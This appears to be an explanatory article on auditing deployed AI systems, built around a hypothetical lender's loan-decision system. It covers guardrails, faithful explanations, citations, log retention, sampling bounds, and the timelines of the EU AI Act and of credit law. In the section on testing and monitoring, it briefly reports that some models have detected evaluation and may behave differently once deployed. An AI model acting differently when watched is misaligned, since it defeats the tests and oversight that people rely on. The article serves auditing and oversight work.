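# Auditing AI decisions after deployment: guardrails, explanations, references and audit trails

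## What an audit of a deployed AI system is

An audit of a deployed AI system uses evidence to check a system already in use against stated criteria, and reports the findings. Banks, employers, public agencies and hospitals use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job, a benefit or a treatment, and the people affected can rarely see how those decisions were made. An auditor may have to show that the system's limits work, that its outputs come with reasons and sources, and that records are kept from which a decision can be reconstructed. Much of the vocabulary comes from financial auditing, where its meaning became settled over decades, but it is used more loosely for AI, and writers still disagree about what "audit" covers.

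### A lender as an example

A hypothetical consumer lender receives 40,000 loan applications a quarter. It uses a system that runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to written input. The software company that developed the system and sells it under its own name is the provider. The lender, which uses the system under its own authority, is the deployer. Each applicant is an affected person, the person whom the decision concerns. The European Union's AI Act classifies credit scoring as a high-risk use, so heavier legal duties apply.

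For each loan application, the system uses the application form, the applicant's credit file and passages it retrieves from the lender's written lending policy. It recommends approval or refusal and drafts the reasons. A loan officer reads the recommendation, can overrule it, and must sign the decision before any letter is sent. A refusal letter gives the main reasons and cites the policy clause behind each one, such as clause 4.2 when existing repayments exceed 40% of the applicant's income.

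The auditor checks four things here: guardrails, explanations, references and the audit trail. A guardrail is a control that blocks, changes or holds back certain inputs, outputs or actions of a deployed model. The lender's guardrail is a filter that holds back any draft mentioning an applicant's health or ethnicity and sends it to a senior officer. An explanation is a statement of why a system or its user reached a particular decision, such as the reasons in the letter. A reference is a source, such as clause 4.2, that an AI output cites for a statement. An audit trail consists of time-ordered logs (machine-written records of events) and records of human approvals, which together let someone reconstruct a decision.

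Any of these can be present while another is missing. The filter may catch every draft that mentions illness, while the letters that pass it give low income as the reason for refusals that were driven by the applicant's postcode. The guardrail then works, but the explanation is unfaithful because it does not name what drove the decision. Another letter may correctly give high repayments as the reason but cite an unrelated clause about the minimum age of borrowers. The reason and the clause may both be right, but if the lender deletes its logs after thirty days, nobody can show this when the applicant complains in the third month. A lender with perfect logs may also have no filter, so it records letters that should not be sent but does not stop them.

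### Criteria, evidence, finding and report

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) define an audit in *Can AI be Auditable?* as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with predefined standards, regulations or ethical guidelines. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say an audit should give assurance that stated information is accurate, that the organisation meets the applicable standards, or both. They also distinguish two activities that an audit may combine. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as the lender's claim that an officer signs every refusal. Evaluation measures or characterises a property, such as the share of letters whose cited clause supports the stated reason.

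Audit criteria are the rules, standards or promises the auditor checks the system against. A criterion needs to be specific enough that two auditors with the same letter and the same policy should usually agree on whether the letter meets it. "Every refusal letter cites a clause that was in force on the decision date and that supports the stated reason" is specific enough, while "Letters should be well sourced" is too vague. Evidence is anything that helps the auditor judge whether the criterion is met, here the letters, the dated versions of the policy, the logs and the officers' own accounts. The finding is the result of comparing the evidence with the criterion. The report contains the finding, the audit's scope, the auditor's reasoning and any recommendations.

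*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an audit finding. In it, a company's incident logs kept too little of each conversation for investigators to work out what had gone wrong, because routine deletion had removed key data before the investigation began. The finding is accompanied by a risk rating (medium), the likely impact, a recommendation on how long to keep flagged sessions (90 days, for example), management's response, and the department responsible for fixing the problem.

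The choice of criteria can decide an audit's result. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US criminal justice systems use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool discriminated against Black defendants, because its false positive rates (the rates at which it wrongly predicted reoffending) differed by race. The developer replied that the tool met a different fairness criterion, calibration, under which a given score corresponds to the same likelihood of reoffending in every group. Both sides used the same data. So if the lender asks an auditor to confirm that its refusals are "fair", the auditor has nothing to test until someone chooses a measure, and should insist on that choice before looking at any results.

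### Testing, monitoring and assurance

Before release, a provider usually tests a model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. These tests are useful, but *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives several reasons why they cannot replace checks on a system in use. Test environments lack the variety of real use. The same input can produce different outputs at different times. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently once deployed.

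The audited system and the way it is used also change after release. The provider may replace the lender's underlying model with a newer version. Someone at the lender may reword the prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every application. The credit committee may amend the lending policy, which changes the passages the system retrieves. The lender may start accepting self-employed applicants, whose files differ from those in the original tests, and loan officers who once read every recommendation may start signing without reading them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions are no longer met.

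For the lender, those conditions include the model version, the prompt, the edition of the policy and the dates covered. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that a reviewer should be able to reconstruct from the records which approved version was running, where and since when, who could change it, and whether a contested decision was made during a pilot, a partial rollout or full deployment. Without that information, an auditor who examines today's system may learn little about the one that refused an applicant in February.

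Monitoring means measuring a system once it is at least partly in operation, and it may run continuously. Rao and colleagues divide it into six kinds, which examine whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, whether it withstands attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and what its wider effects are. A dashboard of the lender's daily refusal rate is monitoring. It becomes audit evidence only when someone compares the rate with a criterion and reports the result. Monitoring and auditing can overlap. Vadlamani and colleagues want auditing itself to become continuous statistical monitoring of whether a system breaches set constraints. Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major changes.

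Assurance is harder to separate from audit. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), which reports a pilot of an assurance framework on two systems, distinguishes them in three ways. On its account, an audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly takes place after deployment, and is punitive because it determines what is wrong and which norms the system breaks. Assurance also covers the process behind the outcomes, runs throughout the system's life, and aims to improve it. On this view, an audit is one large component of assurance.

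Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" more widely. Birhane and co-authors write of "ecosystem audits" that include how an organisation designs and deploys a system, and Raji and co-authors describe audits that run throughout development. Accounting also uses the word more widely. *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, governs audits of the controls behind a company's financial reports. The wider use suits the lender better, since an auditor who looked only at letters would not learn whether the officers read them before signing.

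"Assurance" also means the degree of confidence that an audit report conveys. Gomez and colleagues explain that auditors normally aim to provide "reasonable assurance", for which they need sufficient and appropriate evidence. Some standards also permit "limited assurance", a lower level for when the auditor carried out fewer procedures or had restricted access.

Much of the work called auditing does not fully meet any of these definitions. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published audits of AI systems as integrated wholes, applies three conditions: an independent auditor, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and a system-level view of risk. The documents it covers met the third condition because the review selected for it, but they fell short on the other two. More than half did not specify the auditor's role, and the criteria varied so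 much that the review classes the work as closer to evaluation than to formal audit.

### Who carries out the audit

The lender's own staff can carry out the audit. An internal audit function is a team within the organisation that reports directly to the board, which gives it some distance from the managers whose work it examines. Gomez and colleagues describe three ways to staff one: entirely in-house, co-sourced (an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists) or fully outsourced to a contractor. A contracted auditor may know far more about language models than the lender's employees, but the lender still pays the fee and may set the scope of the audit.

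An independent auditor has no stake in the result. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not find internal audits credible, partly because organisations carry them out in different ways and seldom publish the results. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms of engagement that prevent companies from doing this, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

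More independent auditors often have less access to the system. Vadlamani and colleagues distinguish three levels. Internal teams typically have white-box access, meaning that they can inspect the model and its training. Trusted outside auditors have partial, or grey-box, access. Researchers, civil society groups and users have black-box access, which lets them send inputs and look at outputs. But even the lender's internal auditors may be unable to see inside a model that belongs to the provider. The lender could audit the provider as its supplier. ISO (2025), the international standards body, called such audits "second party" and internal ones "first party" in the draft of its audit guideline; the current edition is ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026). Without an audit of the provider, the lender's auditor has to trust part of the system without checking it. Brundage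 and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if the underlying model or system has had its own audit.

### Design and operating effectiveness

A control can fail because its design is flawed or because it isn't operated as designed. Under the PCAOB's test, a control's design is effective if the control would prevent or detect the errors that matter when competent people with the necessary authority operate it as prescribed. Its operation is effective if it works as designed and the person performing it has that authority and competence. Suppose the lender's filter searches drafts for the names of illnesses but not for "disability allowance". That is a design flaw, and the filter will let letters containing the phrase through however reliably it runs. If the word list is sound but a software update switched the filter off for nine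 days in May, the failure is in operation. The officer's signature can also fail in operation, when an officer signs a refusal every twenty seconds or has no real power to overrule the system.

The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily produce. The table lists them from weakest to strongest and shows how each applies to the lender's filter.

| Method | What the auditor does | What remains open |
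|---|---|---|
| Asking (inquiry) | Asks the system's manager whether the filter ran all quarter | The manager may be mistaken, or have a motive to say yes |
| Observing | Watches the filter hold back a draft | Whether it did so on other days |
| Inspecting records | Reads the filter's log and the senior officers' decisions on held drafts | Whether the log is complete, and which drafts the filter missed |
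| Re-performance | Runs past drafts through the filter again and compares the results with the log | Whether the filter and settings are those in force at the time |

Under the same standard, asking about a control never provides enough evidence by itself that the control is effective. Tests over a longer period provide more evidence than tests over a shorter one, and a short test could miss a filter failure that lasted only nine days. An auditor needs less evidence to conclude that a control does not work than to conclude that it does.

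One assumption from financial auditing fits language models poorly. The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to be less risky than one that depends on an individual, provided the general controls over the company's computing are effective. This makes sense for software that always treats identical inputs identically, such as the lender's word filter, where a different result on re-performance suggests a changed setting or a faulty record. The lender's language model can produce different outputs from the same input. If the auditor reruns an application and the recommendation changes from refuse to approve, the cause may be ordinary variation, and the auditor will need repeated runs to learn how often the recommendation changes. For an applicant near the borderline, that frequency may itself be worth reporting as a finding.

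### What a clean sample proves

No auditor will re-check 40,000 decisions by hand. Suppose the auditor draws 300 at random, compares each with the criteria and finds no fault. The true fault rate may still be above zero. If *q* is the share of faulty decisions in the whole quarter, a randomly drawn decision is sound with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* independent draws are all sound with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *q* at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

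(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, and so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives this exact bound for audits of a tool that screens text for AI authorship. With *n* = 300, the bound is 0.99%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who reported operations without complications that the upper limit is about 3/*n* when *n* exceeds 30. This simpler rule gives 1% for *n* = 300, so a sample with no faults is compatible with up to about 400 faulty decisions among the quarter's 40,000.

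The 95% describes the method, not the probability that the fault rate is below 1%. It means that if 400 decisions were faulty, a random sample of 300 would contain none of them about one time in twenty. With 200 faulty decisions, this would happen more than one time in five.

An auditor can also choose the fault rate to rule out and then calculate the sample size needed, using a formula in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026). Testing several criteria at once raises the chance that at least one clean result is luck. The auditor can correct for this by dividing the 5% allowance for error among the criteria. The numbers for the lender are as follows.

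| Fault rate to rule out | Faulty decisions per quarter | Clean decisions needed, one criterion | Clean decisions needed, four criteria at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,000 | 29 | 42 |
| 1% | 400 | 299 | 437 |
| 0.1% | 40 | 2,995 | 4,380 |

These figures hold only for samples with no faults. One fault in a sample of 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, or about 630 decisions. Under the PCAOB's standard, one deviation does not by itself make a control ineffective, but the auditor has to reconsider the risk and how much more evidence to gather.

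This bound requires random sampling. It does not hold if the lender selected the 300 files or if they all came from one branch, even if every file is clean. The calculation also fails if the cases are not independent or if the auditor keeps drawing files until the results look good, because a sample size that depends on the outcome requires a sequential method. Even a random sample can miss a short failure. A single week supplies only about 23 of the 300 decisions, and if all 23 are clean, the fault rate for that week could still be 12%, or roughly 375 decisions. If the auditor knows that the prompt changed in a particular week, the auditor should sample that week separately.

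The bound also covers only faults that the auditor would recognise. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper on harms in medical trials, lists how thoroughly events were looked for as the first thing to ask about any report of zero events. If the auditor's check of the letters misses half of all faults, the upper limit doubles to about 2%, or 800 decisions a quarter. A check that only confirms that each letter gives reasons will pass every letter whose reasons are untrue, however large the sample.

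## What the rules require, of whom and from when

An auditor of the lender's system can take criteria from the EU's AI Act, data protection and consumer credit law, guidance from financial supervisors, and the lender's own promises. The AI Act sets the most detailed duties, but those for credit scoring don't start until 2 December 2027. An auditor reviewing a loan refused in late 2026 therefore has to rely mostly on other law.

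### Dates under the AI Act

The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European association, notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules* that it also covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons. A system that scores only companies falls outside that wording. Annex I covers AI that is a safety component of a product already under EU safety law, such as a medical device, or is itself such a product.

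The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I systems a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The two main reasons given in its preamble are delays in preparing the technical standards and in setting up the national authorities. Both delays affect auditors, who have few agreed tests to apply without the standards. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, in summer 2026 only a limited number of member states had notified their contact points for supervision, and the European Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft.

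Some systems will be exempt from the duties even after these dates. Under the amended Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was on the market before the start date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. The exemption applies by type and model. According to the law firm Cooley, if one unit was lawfully on the market before the start date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt while the design stays materially unchanged. If the provider first sold the loan system in 2025 and never changes its design significantly, the lender could still use it in 2029 without taking on the high-risk duties.

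That outcome is less likely for a system built on a language model, because providers often replace such models. A recital in the original Act equates "significant change" with "substantial modification". Both terms mean a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A new underlying model might qualify, while a small rewording of the prompt probably would not. Before choosing criteria, the auditor needs the date on which the provider first sold this type of system and a record of design changes since then. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities, such as a benefits agency, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes.

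The table sorts the main EU duties by subject. The dates are those for Annex III systems such as the lender's.

| Subject | Rule | Duty | Who must comply | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | AI Act, Article 9 | Manage risks and test against thresholds set in advance | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Guardrails | Article 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
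| Guardrails | Article 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Guardrails | Article 26(1), (2) and (5) | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Guardrails | Article 5, as amended | Prevent sexual imagery without consent and child sexual abuse material | Provider; a deployer must not use a system to make them | 2 December 2026 |
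| Explanations | Article 13 | Give deployers instructions that let them interpret the output | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Explanations | Article 26(11) | Tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Explanations | Article 86 | Explain an individual decision on request | Deployer | 2 August 2026 on paper, 2 December 2027 in effect |
| Explanations | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Give meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | Controller, here the deployer | Since May 2018 |
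| Records | AI Act, Article 12 | Build in automatic logging | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Records | Article 19 | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Records | Article 26(6) | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Records | Article 72 | Collect and analyse data on performance in use | Provider | 2 August 2026 on paper, 2 December 2027 in effect |

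The provider and the lender both already have a general duty to take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with the system. The 2026 amendment clarifies that they do not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy. An auditor can therefore ask what training the loan officers received, but one officer's poor understanding does not prove a breach.

### Article 86 before December 2027

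Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions. Under the consolidated wording in the European Commission's *Article 86*, the deployer must have based the decision on output from an Annex III high-risk system, other than one used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

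Whether this right already exists depends on how Article 86 interacts with Article 6. The Act's general start date is 2 August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* confirms, and the 2026 regulation postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it was not postponed. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes Annex III systems high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1.

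In slides for national delegations, *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), the European Commission concluded that Article 86 may already apply but has no practical effect, because no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. The slides do not bind any court, and the Commission presented them seven months before the regulation became law. The final text set fixed dates, whereas the proposal had made them depend partly on a later Commission decision, but the reasoning still holds because the division between chapters stayed the same.

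Article 86 requires a system to be high-risk as well as "listed in Annex III", so a lawyer for a refused applicant could make only a weak argument that the article already applies because the list exists. Article 111(2) also exempts operators of systems already on the market from the whole Act, except the Article 5 prohibitions, until the system's design changes significantly on or after the start date. For both reasons, an auditor should not report a breach of Article 86 for a loan refused in December 2026. The Commission's reasoning also covers Article 72, which is in Chapter IX too.

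### Controls and human oversight

Article 9 requires the provider to test a high-risk system before release. *Article 9*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, calls for "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". An auditor can check "prior" by comparing dates. If the document setting a pass mark of 95% is dated later than the test results, the provider may have chosen the mark to fit them.

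Article 15, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, requires the system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The article contains no figures, but the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The provider must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Those declared levels are the best available criterion for the lender's auditor, who can compare them with results on the lender's own applications.

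The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to build human oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. This two-person rule does not apply to credit scoring, so one loan officer can oversee the system's output.

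The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the lender, as deployer, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The provider has failed in its duty if the software gives officers no way to reject a recommendation, and the lender has failed if the software allows rejection but managers forbid it. An officer who has full authority but must sign 400 files in a day may also lack the necessary "support", although the article sets no maximum workload.

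IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, asks for proof of oversight that covers a named reviewer, that person's decision authority, the trigger for intervening, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It warns that an organisational chart is not an oversight control. For the record of abnormal behaviour, the lender could keep a file on the nine days in May when its filter was off, showing who noticed, who decided what to do, and what happened to the letters already sent.

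Deployers must also monitor the system in use. If the lender has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. It must report a serious incident immediately, starting with the provider. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance fulfil the basic monitoring duty by complying with those rules. An auditor of a bank would therefore take the monitoring criteria from banking law, but the duty to assign competent overseers would still come from the AI Act.

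The Act's most explicit guardrail rule is in Article 5, which since 2 December 2026 has prohibited certain AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider may not supply a system designed for this purpose. It also may not supply one that, without significant technical modification, foreseeably and reproducibly generates such material, unless the system has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent this and correct misuse. The preamble lists possible safeguards, including refusal training (training a model to decline certain requests), prompt guardrails and content filters. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so generating it by accident is not a breach. Cooley notes that systems already on the market are not exempt.

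### When the deployer becomes the provider

The division of duties applies when the lender buys a system made for credit decisions. It would change if the lender configured a general-purpose assistant to assess applicants. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The lender would be responsible for the risk management, testing and logging in Articles 9 to 15, probably without the technical knowledge to carry them out.

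The European Union strengthened the original provider's duty to help in such cases. The provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the provider clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The auditor should check the contract or terms of use for such a clause before relying on the provider's cooperation.

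A provider can also argue that its Annex III system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, for example if it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this assessment before release and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. This argument would fail for the lender's system because the Act always treats an Annex III system as high-risk if it profiles people, and assessing an applicant's finances to predict repayment is profiling.

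### Explanations under data protection and credit law

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and the 2026 amendments to the AI Act leave this right in place. The controller, which is the organisation that determines why and how personal data are used, must provide the information. When a lender makes its own loan decisions, the controller is the lender, not the software company.

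The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing either to provide meaningful information about the logic of the assessment or to explain sufficiently why it could not. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company had to disclose.

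The judgment in case C-203/22 came on 27 February 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the controller must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their personal data went into the decision and how. The word "actually" matters to an auditor because a leaflet on how lenders usually assess income does not meet this requirement, and neither does a letter that gives low income as the reason for a refusal based on postcode.

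Handing over the algorithm is not enough either, because an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. Most applicants could not work out why a lender refused them from a formula with 200 weighted terms, and a copy of a language model's parameters would be even less useful to them. The person must be able to understand the decision and challenge it.

The Court said it could be appropriate to include a counterfactual, which states how far different personal data would have led to a different result. It did not say that every explanation must include one. Suppose an applicant earns €2,000 a month and already repays €900, or 45% of income. The letter could say that repayments of €800 or less would have met the 40% limit in clause 4.2. This is useful only if it is true. If the system would still have recommended refusal at €800, the applicant could act on the letter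 and pay down debt for nothing.

A controller cannot automatically refuse access by citing trade secrets. If it believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out national laws that exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is involved. A lender may therefore have to hand over information about how the system works that its supplier will not reveal, so the auditor should check whether the contract entitles the lender to that information.

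Article 15(1)(h) mainly concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. An officer signs every refusal at the lender, but the signature alone does not settle whether the article applies. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21, December 2023), the Court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. An officer who approves a recommendation every twenty seconds may add too little to take the decision outside the rule. If the officers do assess each file, the applicant's right under the article is much less certain.

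Article 86 of the AI Act would help in that situation, because it covers decisions that a person takes on the basis of AI output. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and consumer lending has a newer rule. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225) requires member states to apply their implementing laws from 20 November 2026. When a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if the decision is not based on it alone, the consumer can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic, express a view, and ask for a review by a person. For a consumer loan refused in December 2026, the national law implementing this directive is therefore likely to be a better criterion than Article 86.

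### Logs and how long to keep them

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. For most systems, including the lender's, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* defines the events to be recorded only by their purpose. Logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system's operation. The provider has to work out which entries achieve this.

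Only remote biometric identification has a minimum list. Its logs must contain:

- the start and end date and time of each use;
- the reference database against which the system checked the input;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

No equivalent rule requires the lender's log to record the prompt, the policy passages the system retrieved, or the officer who signed. An auditor who needs these to reconstruct a refusal can reasonably argue that nobody could monitor the system properly without them, but the report should present that argument as an interpretation of Article 12.

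Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* sets out the provider's duty to keep logs, and Article 26(6) sets out the deployer's. Each must keep any logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions under EU governance rules must keep the logs with their other regulatory documentation, so they may have to keep them longer.

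The lender that deletes its logs after thirty days would clearly break this rule once it applies. Six months may also be too short, since a borrower can dispute a decision long afterwards. The phrase "under its control" can also create a gap. If the system runs on the provider's servers, the lender may assume that the provider keeps the logs while the provider deletes them at the customer's request. The auditor should ask both to retrieve the log of one old decision. IAPP observes that mid-market companies usually have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover the AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the records.

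Article 72 also requires the provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse information on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers and Post-Market Monitoring Plan*. Deployers may supply some of this information. The monitoring needs a written plan. The 2026 regulation removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for the plan, and the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. *Article 72*, a question-and-answer guide to the provision, says that a financial institution that supplies its own credit-scoring system can build the necessary elements into its existing monitoring if the protection is equivalent.

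### The United States and Canada

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before language models existed. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, generally require a creditor to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application. For consumer loans, the notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. This duty falls on the creditor, not its software supplier, and the rule has no exception for systems that are hard to explain.

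Regulation B also bars a creditor from saying only that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. If the lender operated in the United States, a letter that said only "refused under clause 4.2" would probably be inadequate, while "your existing repayments are too high in relation to your income" would be specific enough. For consumer credit, the lender must also keep the application, the information it used and the statement of reasons for 25 months, more than four times the AI Act's minimum for logs.

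For banks, auditors can also draw criteria from supervisory guidance on model risk, the risk of loss or bad decisions from models that are wrong or misused by staff. For years the main American guidance was SR 11-7, issued in 2011, which bank regulators replaced in April 2026. The new guidance reportedly leaves out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision). If so, an auditor could apply it to a bank's conventional credit-scoring model but not to the language model that drafts its letters. Such guidance describes what supervisors expect but does not have the force of law.

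The other American rules can change quickly. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024, to take effect in February 2026, and then in 2025 moved the date to 30 June 2026. An auditor there has to establish which version, if any, was in force on the date of each decision. California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 on automated technology in significant decisions, including lending, and set 1 January 2027 as the compliance date. The rules give people notice, a right to opt out in many cases, and access to information about the logic used. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a system could fall outside them if a loan officer genuinely reviews its decisions. California's privacy statute also exempts personal information that comes under federal financial privacy law, which covers much of what a lender holds.

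Canada took a broader approach for its financial sector. In Guideline E-23, the federal supervisor OSFI expects federally regulated financial institutions to manage model risk throughout a model's life. The guideline explicitly covers AI and takes effect on 1 May 2027. It too is supervisory guidance, not a statute, but institutions that ignore it can expect OSFI to respond.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have common criteria. The accord places no duty on lenders that use these companies' models and gives no rights to people who are refused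 loans.

### Error rates and citations

None of these rules sets a maximum error rate for a guardrail. Article 9 of the AI Act comes closest by requiring probabilistic thresholds, but the provider chooses them. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Under the preamble to the prohibition on intimate imagery, safeguards are adequate if they align with the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The GDPR and Regulation B instead concern what people are told.

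If the lender's filter misses 2% of the drafts that mention an applicant's health, none of these provisions determines whether that rate is acceptable. The auditor has to take a threshold from the provider's documents or the lender's policy, or have the lender set one before the test. If a missed draft leads to a refusal that unlawfully discriminates against a disabled applicant, a low error rate does not excuse that refusal, even if the filter caught every other case.

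The rules also contain no general duty to cite sources, although some require an organisation to say where data came from. Under Article 15(1)(g) of the GDPR, a person can ask for any available information about the source of personal data that the controller did not collect from them. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that refuses someone based on a credit report to name the agency that supplied it. Article 12 of the AI Act requires biometric systems to log the reference database. None of these duties requires an AI output to cite a source for each statement, or requires a cited source to support the statement.

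A refusal letter could therefore satisfy the explanation rules by giving specific, truthful reasons, without mentioning clause 4.2. The lender cites clauses in its letters because its own policy requires it. If a letter gives the right reason but cites the clause on minimum age, the auditor should report a breach of that policy. The mistake becomes a legal matter if it misleads the applicant about why the lender refused the loan.

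## Guardrails: whether they are in place and whether they work

The law largely lets the provider and the lender decide what error rate is acceptable for a guardrail. The auditor still has to check whether the lender's filter ran on every decision and measure how often it made mistakes. Both tasks depend on knowing which parts of the system count as guardrails.

### What counts as a guardrail

To count as a guardrail, a control must be separate from the model and able to block, change or hold back an input, output or action. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) expresses this separation as *y*′ = G(*y*), where *y* is the model's output for a prompt *x*, G is the guardrail and *y*′ is what the user receives. An auditor can therefore test G without the model by giving it outputs the auditor has written. The formula describes output guardrails, but an input filter is also separate, because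 it acts on *x* before the model runs.

A model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests does not meet this definition. It is part of the model, so it has no settings an auditor can read and leaves no record of its own. The lender's written rule that letters must not mention an applicant's health is not a guardrail either. It is a criterion, and does not itself stop a draft that breaks it from reaching the applicant.

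Monitoring that only reports also falls outside the definition, although the same software can also act as a guardrail. The content filter on Microsoft's Azure service has an "annotate only" setting that labels harmful text without blocking it. An auditor who sees labels in the log could easily conclude that the filter was blocking text.

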